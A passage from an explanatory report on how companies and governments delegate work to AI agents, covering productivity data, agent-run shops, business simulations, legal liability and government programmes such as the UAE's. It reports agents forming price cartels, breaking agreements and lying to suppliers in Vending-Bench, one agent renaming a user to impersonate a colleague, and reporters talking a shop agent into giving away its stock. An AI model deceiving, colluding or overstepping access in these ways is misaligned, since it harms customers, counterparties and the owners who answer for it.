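In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its sample size and question framing. McKinsey's finding that 80% of respondents feel more productive deserves similar caution.

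Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose that 55% of the work becomes 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. If the 55% took no time at all, the job would still be only 2.2 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. METR's doubling refers to growth in test scores rather than the amount of research done, so this calculation shows only that the two figures need not conflict.

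In 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, coding activity per release more than doubled (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). At least four things could explain the gap.

One limit is review, because someone usually has to check code before a company releases it. Anthropic said in June that human review had become the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its October study of its own staff found that in some teams, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

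Coordination takes time too. In the same study, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But those hours include all the time agents spent computing and using tools, even on hopeless approaches.

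Limited demand seems the likelier explanation for the downloads. Review and coordination can't explain them, because both delay software before its release, and people download it only afterwards. Agents can write another calendar app in an afternoon, but people who already have one may not want it.

The measurements could also overstate or understate how much work agents do. An agent that saves its work in many small pieces may raise the count of coding activity without producing more software. Download counts miss software that a company builds for its own use, even if that software saves the company money. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it in-house.

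The evidence for review and coordination is the most direct, but most of it comes from one company. If demand is also weak, hiring more reviewers would lead to more releases but not many more users.

### Customer service, finance and procurement

The best-known case of a company relying too heavily on AI is in customer service. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

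In terms of the delegation rule, Klarna seems to have counted the wages it saved but underestimated the errors. The assistant's share of chats can also overstate its share of the work. Suppose a routine chat takes a person five minutes and a difficult one takes twenty. If the assistant handles two routine chats for every difficult one left to staff, it handles two-thirds of the chats but saves only a third of the staff time.

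There is less public evidence about finance, even though paying invoices is a good task to delegate to agents. Anthropic reports that its accounts-payable team processes more invoices as it uses more AI, and that its lawyers process more contracts. But Anthropic is growing so fast that it would have had more of both anyway. To tell whether the agents saved money, one would also need to know how many people checked the invoices and how many wrong payments the company made.

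The nearest figure for procurement in McKinsey's survey covers supply-chain management as a whole. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply-chain management, 41% reported lower costs, mostly by 10% or less. The question covered every kind of AI, so the savings could have come from a program that forecasts how many valves a factory will need, rather than from agents negotiating with suppliers.

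### Managers and junior staff

So far, companies have cut fewer jobs because of AI than their own managers expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had contributed to a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction. If they are overestimating by the same proportion as last year's respondents, the real share will be about 17%. Even the 14% may be too high, because it relies on respondents' beliefs, and a company that was going to cut jobs anyway may prefer to give AI as the reason.

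There is little direct evidence that agents have removed layers of management. Ewens and Giroud's study of American firms covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. At Anthropic, managers now make twice as many code contributions as before. This might mean the company needs fewer people who only manage, or just that coding has become easy enough for managers to do some between meetings. Meanwhile, engineers spend more time assigning work to agents and checking it. Some management work may therefore be moving to people who aren't called managers, which an organisation chart wouldn't show.

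Anthropic reports that junior people made up 27% of its technical hires in January 2025 and 9% in June 2026. Over the same period, their share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The company says that independence and judgement now matter more when it hires. Agents are a plausible cause of the decline, since they can do many of the small programming tasks that once went to beginners.

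But a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer jobs for beginners. If a company hires 100 technical staff one year and 300 the next, including 27 juniors each time, the junior share falls from 27% to 9%. Anthropic's technical teams did keep growing. A fast-growing company may also prefer experienced people because it has no time to train beginners. Anthropic did not compare similar teams with and without agents, so its study doesn't show how much of the fall was due to agents. Its hiring is also weak evidence about other employers, few of which have 30,000 agents at work or can attract as many experienced applicants.

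## Can agents run a whole business?

AI agents have run small businesses in public experiments, but always with people on hand to help. An office shop run by an agent mostly stopped losing money once the agent had better tools and stricter procedures. A boutique and a café that opened under agents in 2026 spent far more than they earned in their first months. Some people still expect firms made up entirely of agents to emerge, and think they would have advantages that can't appear in a small shop.

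### The case for the fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of this argument in a January 2025 essay. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his complaint that people think about how smart each AI will be and overlook that AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

A company might spend ten years training an excellent engineer, and it has to train each one separately. If the engineer were an AI, the company could run a thousand copies, each with the same experience. Agents could also pool what they learn. A human buyer who discovers that a supplier sends too few valves has to tell her colleagues, who may forget, whereas agents that share a memory could all have the information immediately.

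Patel also imagines an AI chief executive with enough computing power to follow everything in the company. If 10,000 employees each write two pages a day, a human chief executive who reads a page in two minutes would need 83 working days to read one day's output, so she relies on summaries. An AI that could read it all would not face the limit on managers' time that Garicano's theory of hierarchies depends on. Finally, the owners of a successful automated firm could copy the whole firm. Human companies can't easily do this, because so much of how they work is in people's heads.

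Google, which sells AI, sponsored *What will automated firms look like?*, an animated version of the argument. One weakness in the argument itself is that it assumes an agent can acquire ten years of experience in the first place. Much of what a good engineer knows is tacit, meaning she can use it but couldn't write it down. The agents in the experiments below kept much of their experience as written notes, and copying notes passes on only what is in them.

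Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh point out, and a manager built on the same model may not notice them. Competition could drive firms with bad judgement out of business, but not if all the competitors rent the same two or three models. Landlords, customers and courts may also insist on dealing with a person they can hold to a promise.

### An office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack, change prices, and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves.

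Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests such as Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money. Anthropic reported that the steepest loss came from a batch of metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also worked with two other AI agents. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set targets and approved financial decisions, and Clothius designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and by December 2025 it rarely had a loss-making week.

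The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff had also grown tired of trying to trick it. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

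People also helped the agents by approving purchases, delivering goods, stacking shelves and sorting out trouble with customers. A shop that paid market wages for this work might still have lost money.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs had already built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine. In one run of the first version, in early 2025, an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

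Agents start with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 on average, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000, as Futurism reported. This is clear progress, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about eight times Opus 4.6's result.

In the Arena version, agents compete at the same location and can email one another. In a test published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because an agent's earnings in the Arena depend partly on its rivals.

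### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000, a corporate card and the job of running the shop with human employees. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month for three years. Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

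The shop is losing money, though it's unclear how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. A month later, an SFGate reporter found that the balance was $60,000, which would be a loss of only $40,000. The two reports would be consistent if the $62,000 were also the money left. SFGate also reported that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, which is *a* in the delegation rule.

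Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. It works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and is dormant in between, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in. By 12 May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), which cites an Associated Press story. Sales averaged about $240 a day, too little to justify the title of a PYMNTS article published three days later, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, some of the spending was for setting up, so the first month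 may make the café look worse than it is.

Both businesses depend on people for more than manual work. One of Luna's clerks told IEEE Spectrum that he more or less runs the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. The founders say they want to find out where agents fail, which they can learn even from a shop that loses money. But Andon Labs also has a product to sell, Pion, which it announced in September and describes as a platform that can run any company autonomously.

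Pulsia, another vendor, claims that its agents run more than 2,000 companies, according to TeamDay's *Pulsia Demo*. Setting up an online company costs very little, so this number is no evidence that any of them makes money.

### Work beyond shopkeeping

Larger firms need many more kinds of work than a shop does. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated software company, with internal websites, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. The 175 tasks covered programming, project management, finance and personnel. The best agent completed 24% of them in December 2024, and a newer model completed about 30% in 2025. Agents did worse on administration and finance than on programming, although most people would find the programming harder. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

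The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animations and games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent met this standard on six projects (2.5%). Agents often delivered corrupted files, unfinished work or poor-quality work.

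These results are at least a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since, so neither percentage is a good estimate of what agents can do now. But the results do show that skill at programming doesn't automatically carry over to the rest of a firm's work. An agent that manages stock perfectly could still fail at running a business because it can't produce one usable drawing.

### Failures of capability

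Some failures in these businesses, such as losing track of facts or setting prices badly, came from a lack of capability. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March 2025 it hallucinated a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic reported no repeat of this episode in the second phase, and the rising Vending-Bench scores suggest that newer models lose track less often. Pricing has improved too, partly because the stock list now shows Claudius what it paid. A programmer could have given it that information in the first phase, so some of the improvement is weak evidence of a more capable model.

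Agents that run physical businesses still have memory problems. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of workers, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When old orders drop out of it, the agent can no longer see them. Luna wrote a lateness policy and then forgot it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of its own rules.

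Longer context windows and better databases should help with gloves. They would help less when Luna mistakes an electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps asking staff to remove it. In a real shop, the agent has to work from blurry photographs instead of the accurate text descriptions it gets in a simulation.

### Failures of judgement

An agent can also have the facts and still act in a way that a sensible, honest manager wouldn't. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced it would stop offering discounts, but within days it offered them again. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful makes it too willing to please.

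Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, was supposed to fix this. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This is a small but direct test of Patel's argument. Adding a manager made from the same model gave the shop more supervision but little independent judgement. Clothius was more useful because it had a separate job.

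Stricter instructions eventually reduced the unwise discounts, but Luna still has trouble refusing its staff. According to Entrepreneur, it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

Agents have also deceived and colluded in simulations. In the July test, drinks cost each machine $1.50, and Sol proposed that all three machines charge at least $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). If the three machines shared customers equally at $2.15, each would earn 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per drink sold in the market. If Sol took every customer at $2.14, it would earn 64 cents per drink, nearly three times as much, at least until the others responded.

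Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. It falsely told suppliers it had better offers elsewhere, and it ignored complaints that called for a refund. Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's figure came from standard audits, while Vending-Bench rewards an agent only for the money it has at the end.

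This kind of failure has not become steadily less common with newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the earlier models' tactics and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

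Companies would be under pressure to choose less honest agents if honesty always cost money, but it may not. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, although the claim came from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Models may also behave differently when they treat the business as a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

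### Who signs, who owes and who gets sued

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and can bind them to contracts. No major legal system treats software as a person, so AI agents are not agents in this sense, and they can't own money, owe it or be sued for it. Luna chose everything in Andon Market, but Andon Labs signed the lease, as blooloop reported.

Software can still form contracts on behalf of the people and companies that use it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows this even when no person has reviewed the terms. Whoever uses the software owes whatever the contract requires. Claudius once offered an Anthropic employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. If the employee had accepted and done the work, the company running the shop would probably have owed the difference.

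The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this in effect meant that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

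The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an agent that spends money. It also doesn't settle what happens when the customer should have doubted the agent. A company is usually bound by an employee who exceeds their authority if the company gave the customer good reason to believe the employee had it. Moffatt had good reason to believe an airline's website, but a customer who spends hours persuading an AI agent to give away a vending machine's stock has much less reason to believe the agent is allowed to.

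Price-fixing is a harder case. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if one of them breaks it the next day. If real companies' agents had exchanged Sol's emails, the authorities would pursue the companies. But criminal penalties usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count if the owners had only asked their agents to make money.

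The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might already let software act much like a legal person, without becoming one, by controlling a company. A founder would set up a limited liability company, whose owners are called members, and write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the software's decisions. The founder would then transfer money to the company and resign as its only member. The company could still own property, make contracts and sue, but no human would own or control it. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override such a rule, or that two companies could own each other.

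Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted that this could work but considered it dangerous, because fines and prison deter people with something to lose and such a company would contain no people. He also doubted that any one state could prevent it, since founders can register wherever the rules are loosest. Matthew Scherer (2019), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, replied that legislators never intended Bayern's reading of the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. No court has settled the question.

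Even if Bayern is right about the law, a company with no members would still need others to be willing to deal with it. Suppose such a company had signed Andon Market's lease. In September 2026 the landlord would have been relying on about $60,000 in the company's account, with roughly $230,000 of rent still to be paid. A careful landlord would ask a person or a solvent company to guarantee the rent, so a human, or a company with human owners, would again be liable for the business's debts.

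## What are governments handing to agents?

Governments mainly use agents to answer questions, prepare applications and send documents to the right office. Few let an agent decide whether someone gets a permit or a benefit. Some have announced much more ambitious plans. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for instance, aims to move half of its federal services and operations to agents by April 2028.

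### The Agentic State

*The Agentic State*, a May 2025 white paper, gives the fullest account of what an agentic government might look like. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, used to be Estonia's chief information officer. Manuel Kilian runs its publisher, the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, which the World Economic Forum and a German government-technology group set up in 2024. A second version followed in October 2025, with more than 20 contributors, including Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs and Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, whom Ilves was by then advising. This version cites Estonian and Ukrainian systems as evidence that the idea works, so some contributors were in effect vouching for their own programmes. The World Bank supports the follow-up project.

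The May version divides government into ten "layers" and the October version into twelve. Six of the twelve are government work that agents would do: deliver public services, run the internal workflows behind them, monitor whether companies follow regulations, help write policy, respond to crises and buy goods. The other six are what the agents would need: rules to govern them, data, technical infrastructure, cybersecurity, funding, and staff and leaders who can work with them. The May version left the governance of AI largely out of scope and had no separate layers for cybersecurity or public finance, so the October version is more realistic about how much a government would have to build first.

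Policy-making would probably change the most. Ilves and colleagues imagine agents that simulate a proposed regulation, monitor its effects and adjust it continuously. This could fix a badly drafted rule that might otherwise wait years for legislators to return to it. But a builder who follows a rule in March needs to know that it will still apply when the inspector comes in June, and voters need to know who made any changes.

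### A benefit without a form

Suppose a cleaner's employer cuts her hours, and she now qualifies for help with her rent. Today she would have to learn that the benefit exists, find the form, and attach her payslips and lease.

In an agentic state, a government AI agent would keep a record, with a woman's consent, of the benefits she might qualify for. When her employer's payroll report shows a lower income, the agent compares it with the benefit's rules. It takes her rent from the tenancy register and her household from the population register. The tenancy register still lists a flatmate who moved out, so the agent asks her whether he lives there. She says no and confirms the claim. Another agent then approves it, pays the money and sends her a short explanation. An unusual case would go to a caseworker.

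On the ladder of delegation, an agent that finds and prepares the claim is only drafting, because nothing happens until the cleaner confirms. If an agent approves the claim, it acts alone within limits and uses the state's authority rather than hers. A government could therefore abolish the form and still have a caseworker decide every claim.

Ilves and colleagues suggest that agents might process routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. At 97%, an agency that decides 100,000 such claims a month would get 3,000 of them wrong. In a single accuracy figure, a €20 overpayment also counts the same as the wrongful refusal of a year's rent.

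Some of this work doesn't need an agent. Since 2019, Estonia has offered parents family benefits after a birth without making them apply. Its software finds the child in the population register, works out the entitlement by fixed rules and sends the parent an offer to confirm. Ilves and colleagues argue that services built around standard life events fail in complicated cases, such as a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home and has nowhere secure to live. An agent might well help her, but her records are more likely to be incomplete or to conflict. Agents may therefore be most useful in the cases where it is hardest to trust them to decide alone.

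### Half of the UAE's government

In April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Read literally, the plan would let agents act alone in half of the federal government.

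It is unclear what the 50% target is a percentage of. The April announcement refers to sectors, services and operations, while Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, from May, refers to services and operations. By August, officials were talking about "operations, services, and tasks", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose a ministry has 100 services, and ten of them account for 90% of its cases. If the target counts services, the ministry could meet it by converting the 50 least-used ones, which would affect less than a tenth of its cases. Converting the ten busiest instead would affect 90% of its cases but only 10% of its services.

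Under the May framework, a team in each ministry, headed by the minister, sets the ministry's targets and indicators for the change. The government also plans to assess ministers on how quickly they make it, which gives them a reason to choose indicators that are easy to meet. Two bodies have already set themselves a higher target of 75%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

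The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency, now describes the goal as a move to "models supported by Agentic AI". The new wording could make the target much easier to reach, because the work of an official who uses an agent to draft letters but makes every decision herself is arguably "supported" by agentic AI. The change may just be a matter of translation. The strategy also aims to improve the accuracy of government outputs by 90%. A ministry that is already right 95% of the time can't raise its accuracy by 90%, though it could cut its errors by 90% and be right 99.5% of the time. WAM's report gives no starting point for this goal, and no figure for how much of the government had moved to agents after seven months.

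The most concrete product so far is Mira, an assistant that the UAE government plans to open to the public in March 2027. Gulf News' *Meet Mira* reports that officials at the launch event showed it finding a family's expired passports, submitting renewals and returning reference numbers. The reference numbers show that Mira filed the applications, but not that it approved them. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) reports that Mira may ask users to confirm a step, and that some procedures may still need action by the relevant government body. However, Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) quotes the head of government services as saying Mira would apply on people's behalf "proactively". Officials expect Mira to offer every government service by the end of 2027.

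The one claimed result comes from the industry minister, who said that AI had saved his ministry about 14,600 staff hours a year, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). That is about eight employees' time, at 1,800 working hours a year each. The figure equals exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so it may be a rough estimate rather than a count. It covers AI in general, and the minister gave no measure of whether the work got better or worse.

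Much of the plan depends on private companies. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that 17 technology partners had joined FedAI, the shared platform on which ministries will build and run agents. Nine firms, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, will train federal staff, according to *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (WAM, 2026). These firms know the technology well, but they also sell it, so they are poorly placed to teach officials to recognise when a simpler program would do.

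### What other governments' agents do

Other governments have narrower programmes, and several have live systems.

| Programme | What the AI does | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Government24 | Answers questions and leads users to applications | Pilot, March to June 2026 | About 30 million conversations; 54.9% of users went on to an application |
| Ukraine: Diia.AI | Issues income certificates on request | Live | More than 7,000 certificates |
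| Estonia: e-Justice | Classifies documents and routes them | Live | Faster case processing, with no figure |
| Virginia: review of regulations | Flags rules that conflict with the law or repeat one another | Pilot, ordered in July 2025 | No separate figure for the AI |
| Albania: Diella | Helps people obtain documents online | Live since January 2025 | About 36,600 documents by September 2025 |
| Albania: Diella as "minister" | Is meant to take over decisions on public tenders | Announced in September 2025 | None at the announcement |

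South Korea's figures show heavy use, but they are hard to interpret. The 54.9% is a share of users, not conversations, so it doesn't mean the pilot produced 16.5 million applications. People often visit a government portal already intending to apply for something. To find out whether the assistant helped, the ministry would need to compare how many of the assistant's users submitted a valid application with how many similar people did so through the ordinary website.

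Ukraine's assistant goes further because it delivers an official document, an income certificate. The certificate repeats what the state's records already show, so the agent has to identify the right person and the right record but does not have to judge whether that person is entitled to anything. Certificates are therefore a sensible place to start, but success with them is weak evidence that agents can handle harder services.

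In Virginia, then-governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a review in which an AI tool would scan the state's regulations and guidance. His office said when announcing the review that agencies had already cut 26.8% of regulatory requirements and 47.9% of the words in guidance documents, so they made those cuts without the tool. The tool's role is only advisory, because officials still have to follow the legal procedure for changing a regulation.

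Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister that would make Albania's public tenders free of corruption, but until then its work had been helping people get documents on the e-Albania portal. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so a person kept the legal power. Software that scored every bid by the same criteria could make some bribes pointless, but it would do little about an official who writes the criteria to suit one bidder or who controls the software. In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for the head of the agency that had developed Diella, during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging at the agency.

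Cities are further behind, at least judging by the frameworks. *The Agentic City*, from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, describes how a city could use agents to guide residents through permits and route requests between departments. It too leaves public employees in charge of the harder problems. In Dubai, 33 government entities have joined a programme that will first assess more than 300 possible uses and then build prototypes, The National reported.

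### Why so few agents decide

Most of these systems provide information, draft text or route correspondence. The Inter-American Development Bank similarly finds that the most visible uses of AI in government are chatbots and drafting tools, and that people still make the decisions and take responsibility for them. The delegation rule explains part of this, since a misrouted letter does much less harm than a wrongful refusal. The World Economic Forum's readiness map shows the same pattern, and many countries limit automated decisions by law. Practical obstacles would slow down even a government that was willing to accept the risk.

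Old data systems are probably the most common obstacle. The information needed for one decision may be spread over a 30-year-old database, a scanned letter and a caseworker's notes. Ilves and colleagues cite a 2023 survey from the hardware company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, in which 73% of British public-sector organisations kept their most valuable data on their own premises, making it harder to share. They argue that agents can read messy records without a government having to clean them up first.

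This is persuasive for finding information, but less so for making decisions. If two registers give different addresses for the cleaner, an agent can detect the conflict but can't settle which register has legal priority. The UAE seems to recognise this. According to Dubai Media Office, the Cabinet also adopted policies at the April meeting that launched its target, making digital records the official source of core data and setting rules for sharing them.

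An agent also needs permission to act for someone. If the cleaner gives an agent her password, the benefits office sees only that she logged in. It can't tell whether she or the agent declared that the flatmate had left, which matters if the declaration is false. A better system would give the agent its own identity and a limited mandate, for example to claim housing benefits until December but not to change her bank account. Ilves and colleagues raise the possibility of such a "power-of-attorney" for agents but don't settle when an agent's output should count as a binding public act.

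Procurement is slow for a different reason. Governments usually specify a product, approve it and then use it for years, but the model behind an agent may change several times in one year. An agency that tested an agent in January may be running a noticeably different one in June. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) argue in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that agents worsen the weaknesses of public oversight, which relies on separate compliance units and occasional approvals rather than continuous supervision.

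Ilves and colleagues suggest paying suppliers for outcomes instead. This would give a supplier a reason to keep improving the agent, but how well it works depends heavily on the outcome chosen. If the agency pays €5 for every case closed, the supplier earns the same from a hasty refusal as from a careful approval. If it pays only for decisions that aren't overturned on appeal, the supplier gains when claimants don't know how to appeal.

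### When citizens have agents too

Citizens can also use agents to fill in forms, challenge refusals and comment on proposed rules, without waiting for a ministry to procure them. An agent can draft an appeal from just the refusal letter and the published rules.

Many public procedures work partly because they are tedious. Anyone may appeal against a parking fine or a refused benefit, but most people don't, and agencies hire staff on that assumption. Economists sometimes defend the tedium as a filter, on the theory that people with strong claims will put up with more trouble than people with weak ones.

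Evidence from the United States suggests that the filter works badly, at least for disability benefits. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019) studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by about 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by about 16%. The closures therefore discouraged many people who would have qualified, and the effects were larger for people with little education and low earnings. An agent that helped these people apply could do a lot of good.

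Agents could help more people appeal against government decisions and still leave fewer of them with a correct decision, if agencies can't hear the extra appeals. In an invented example, an agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 1,000 of them wrongly. At present 1,000 people appeal, of whom 300 have been wrongly refused, and the agency has enough staff to hear every case and correct all 300 errors. Agents then make appealing almost effortless, and 6,000 people appeal each month, including 900 of the 1,000 who were wrongly refused. If the agency can still hear only 1,000 appeals a month, and takes them in the order they arrive, it will correct about 150 errors a month instead of 300. After a year, 60,000 appeals will be waiting, which is five years' work.

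Automated submissions have already swamped a public procedure. In 2017, the American communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with simple software. Identity checks could catch comments filed under false names, but they would not solve the problem for appeals, because each appeal must concern a real decision about a real person.

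The agency could hire more staff, but it would need to hear 2,000 appeals a month just to correct as many errors as before. It could charge a fee, but that would deter the cleaner more than a landlord. It could also use its own agents to sort the appeals and send the strongest to staff first. This may be the most practical option, though an agent that puts an appeal at the back of a five-year queue has nearly decided it. Ilves and colleagues ask whether people should have to wait longer or pay to reach a human official, so that heavy use doesn't make automated services unworkable. That would bring back friction for people who believe the machine is wrong.

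Cheap appeals might also improve the original decisions. In the earlier delegation-rule example, a wrong refusal caused a total loss of €5,000, but the agency bore only €300 of it on average. Suppose that was because one in ten wrongly refused claimants appealed, and each appeal cost the agency €3,000. If cheap appeals led nine in ten to appeal, the agency's average cost would rise to €2,700, and it would have a much stronger reason to get the decision right the first time.

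Who benefits will depend on who has a good agent. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that unequal access to agents could widen existing gaps, but that agents could also narrow them under the right conditions. A landlord with an expensive agent might contest every tax assessment, while a cleaner with a free one might miss a deadline. A government can reduce this gap by giving everyone the same agent, as the UAE plans to do with Mira. But a government agent may be good at renewing a passport and much less useful for challenging a government refusal. Claimants would still need the option of using an agent from someone else, such as a charity or a trade union, and a government portal that accepts it.

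## Can an agent lawfully decide a citizen's case?

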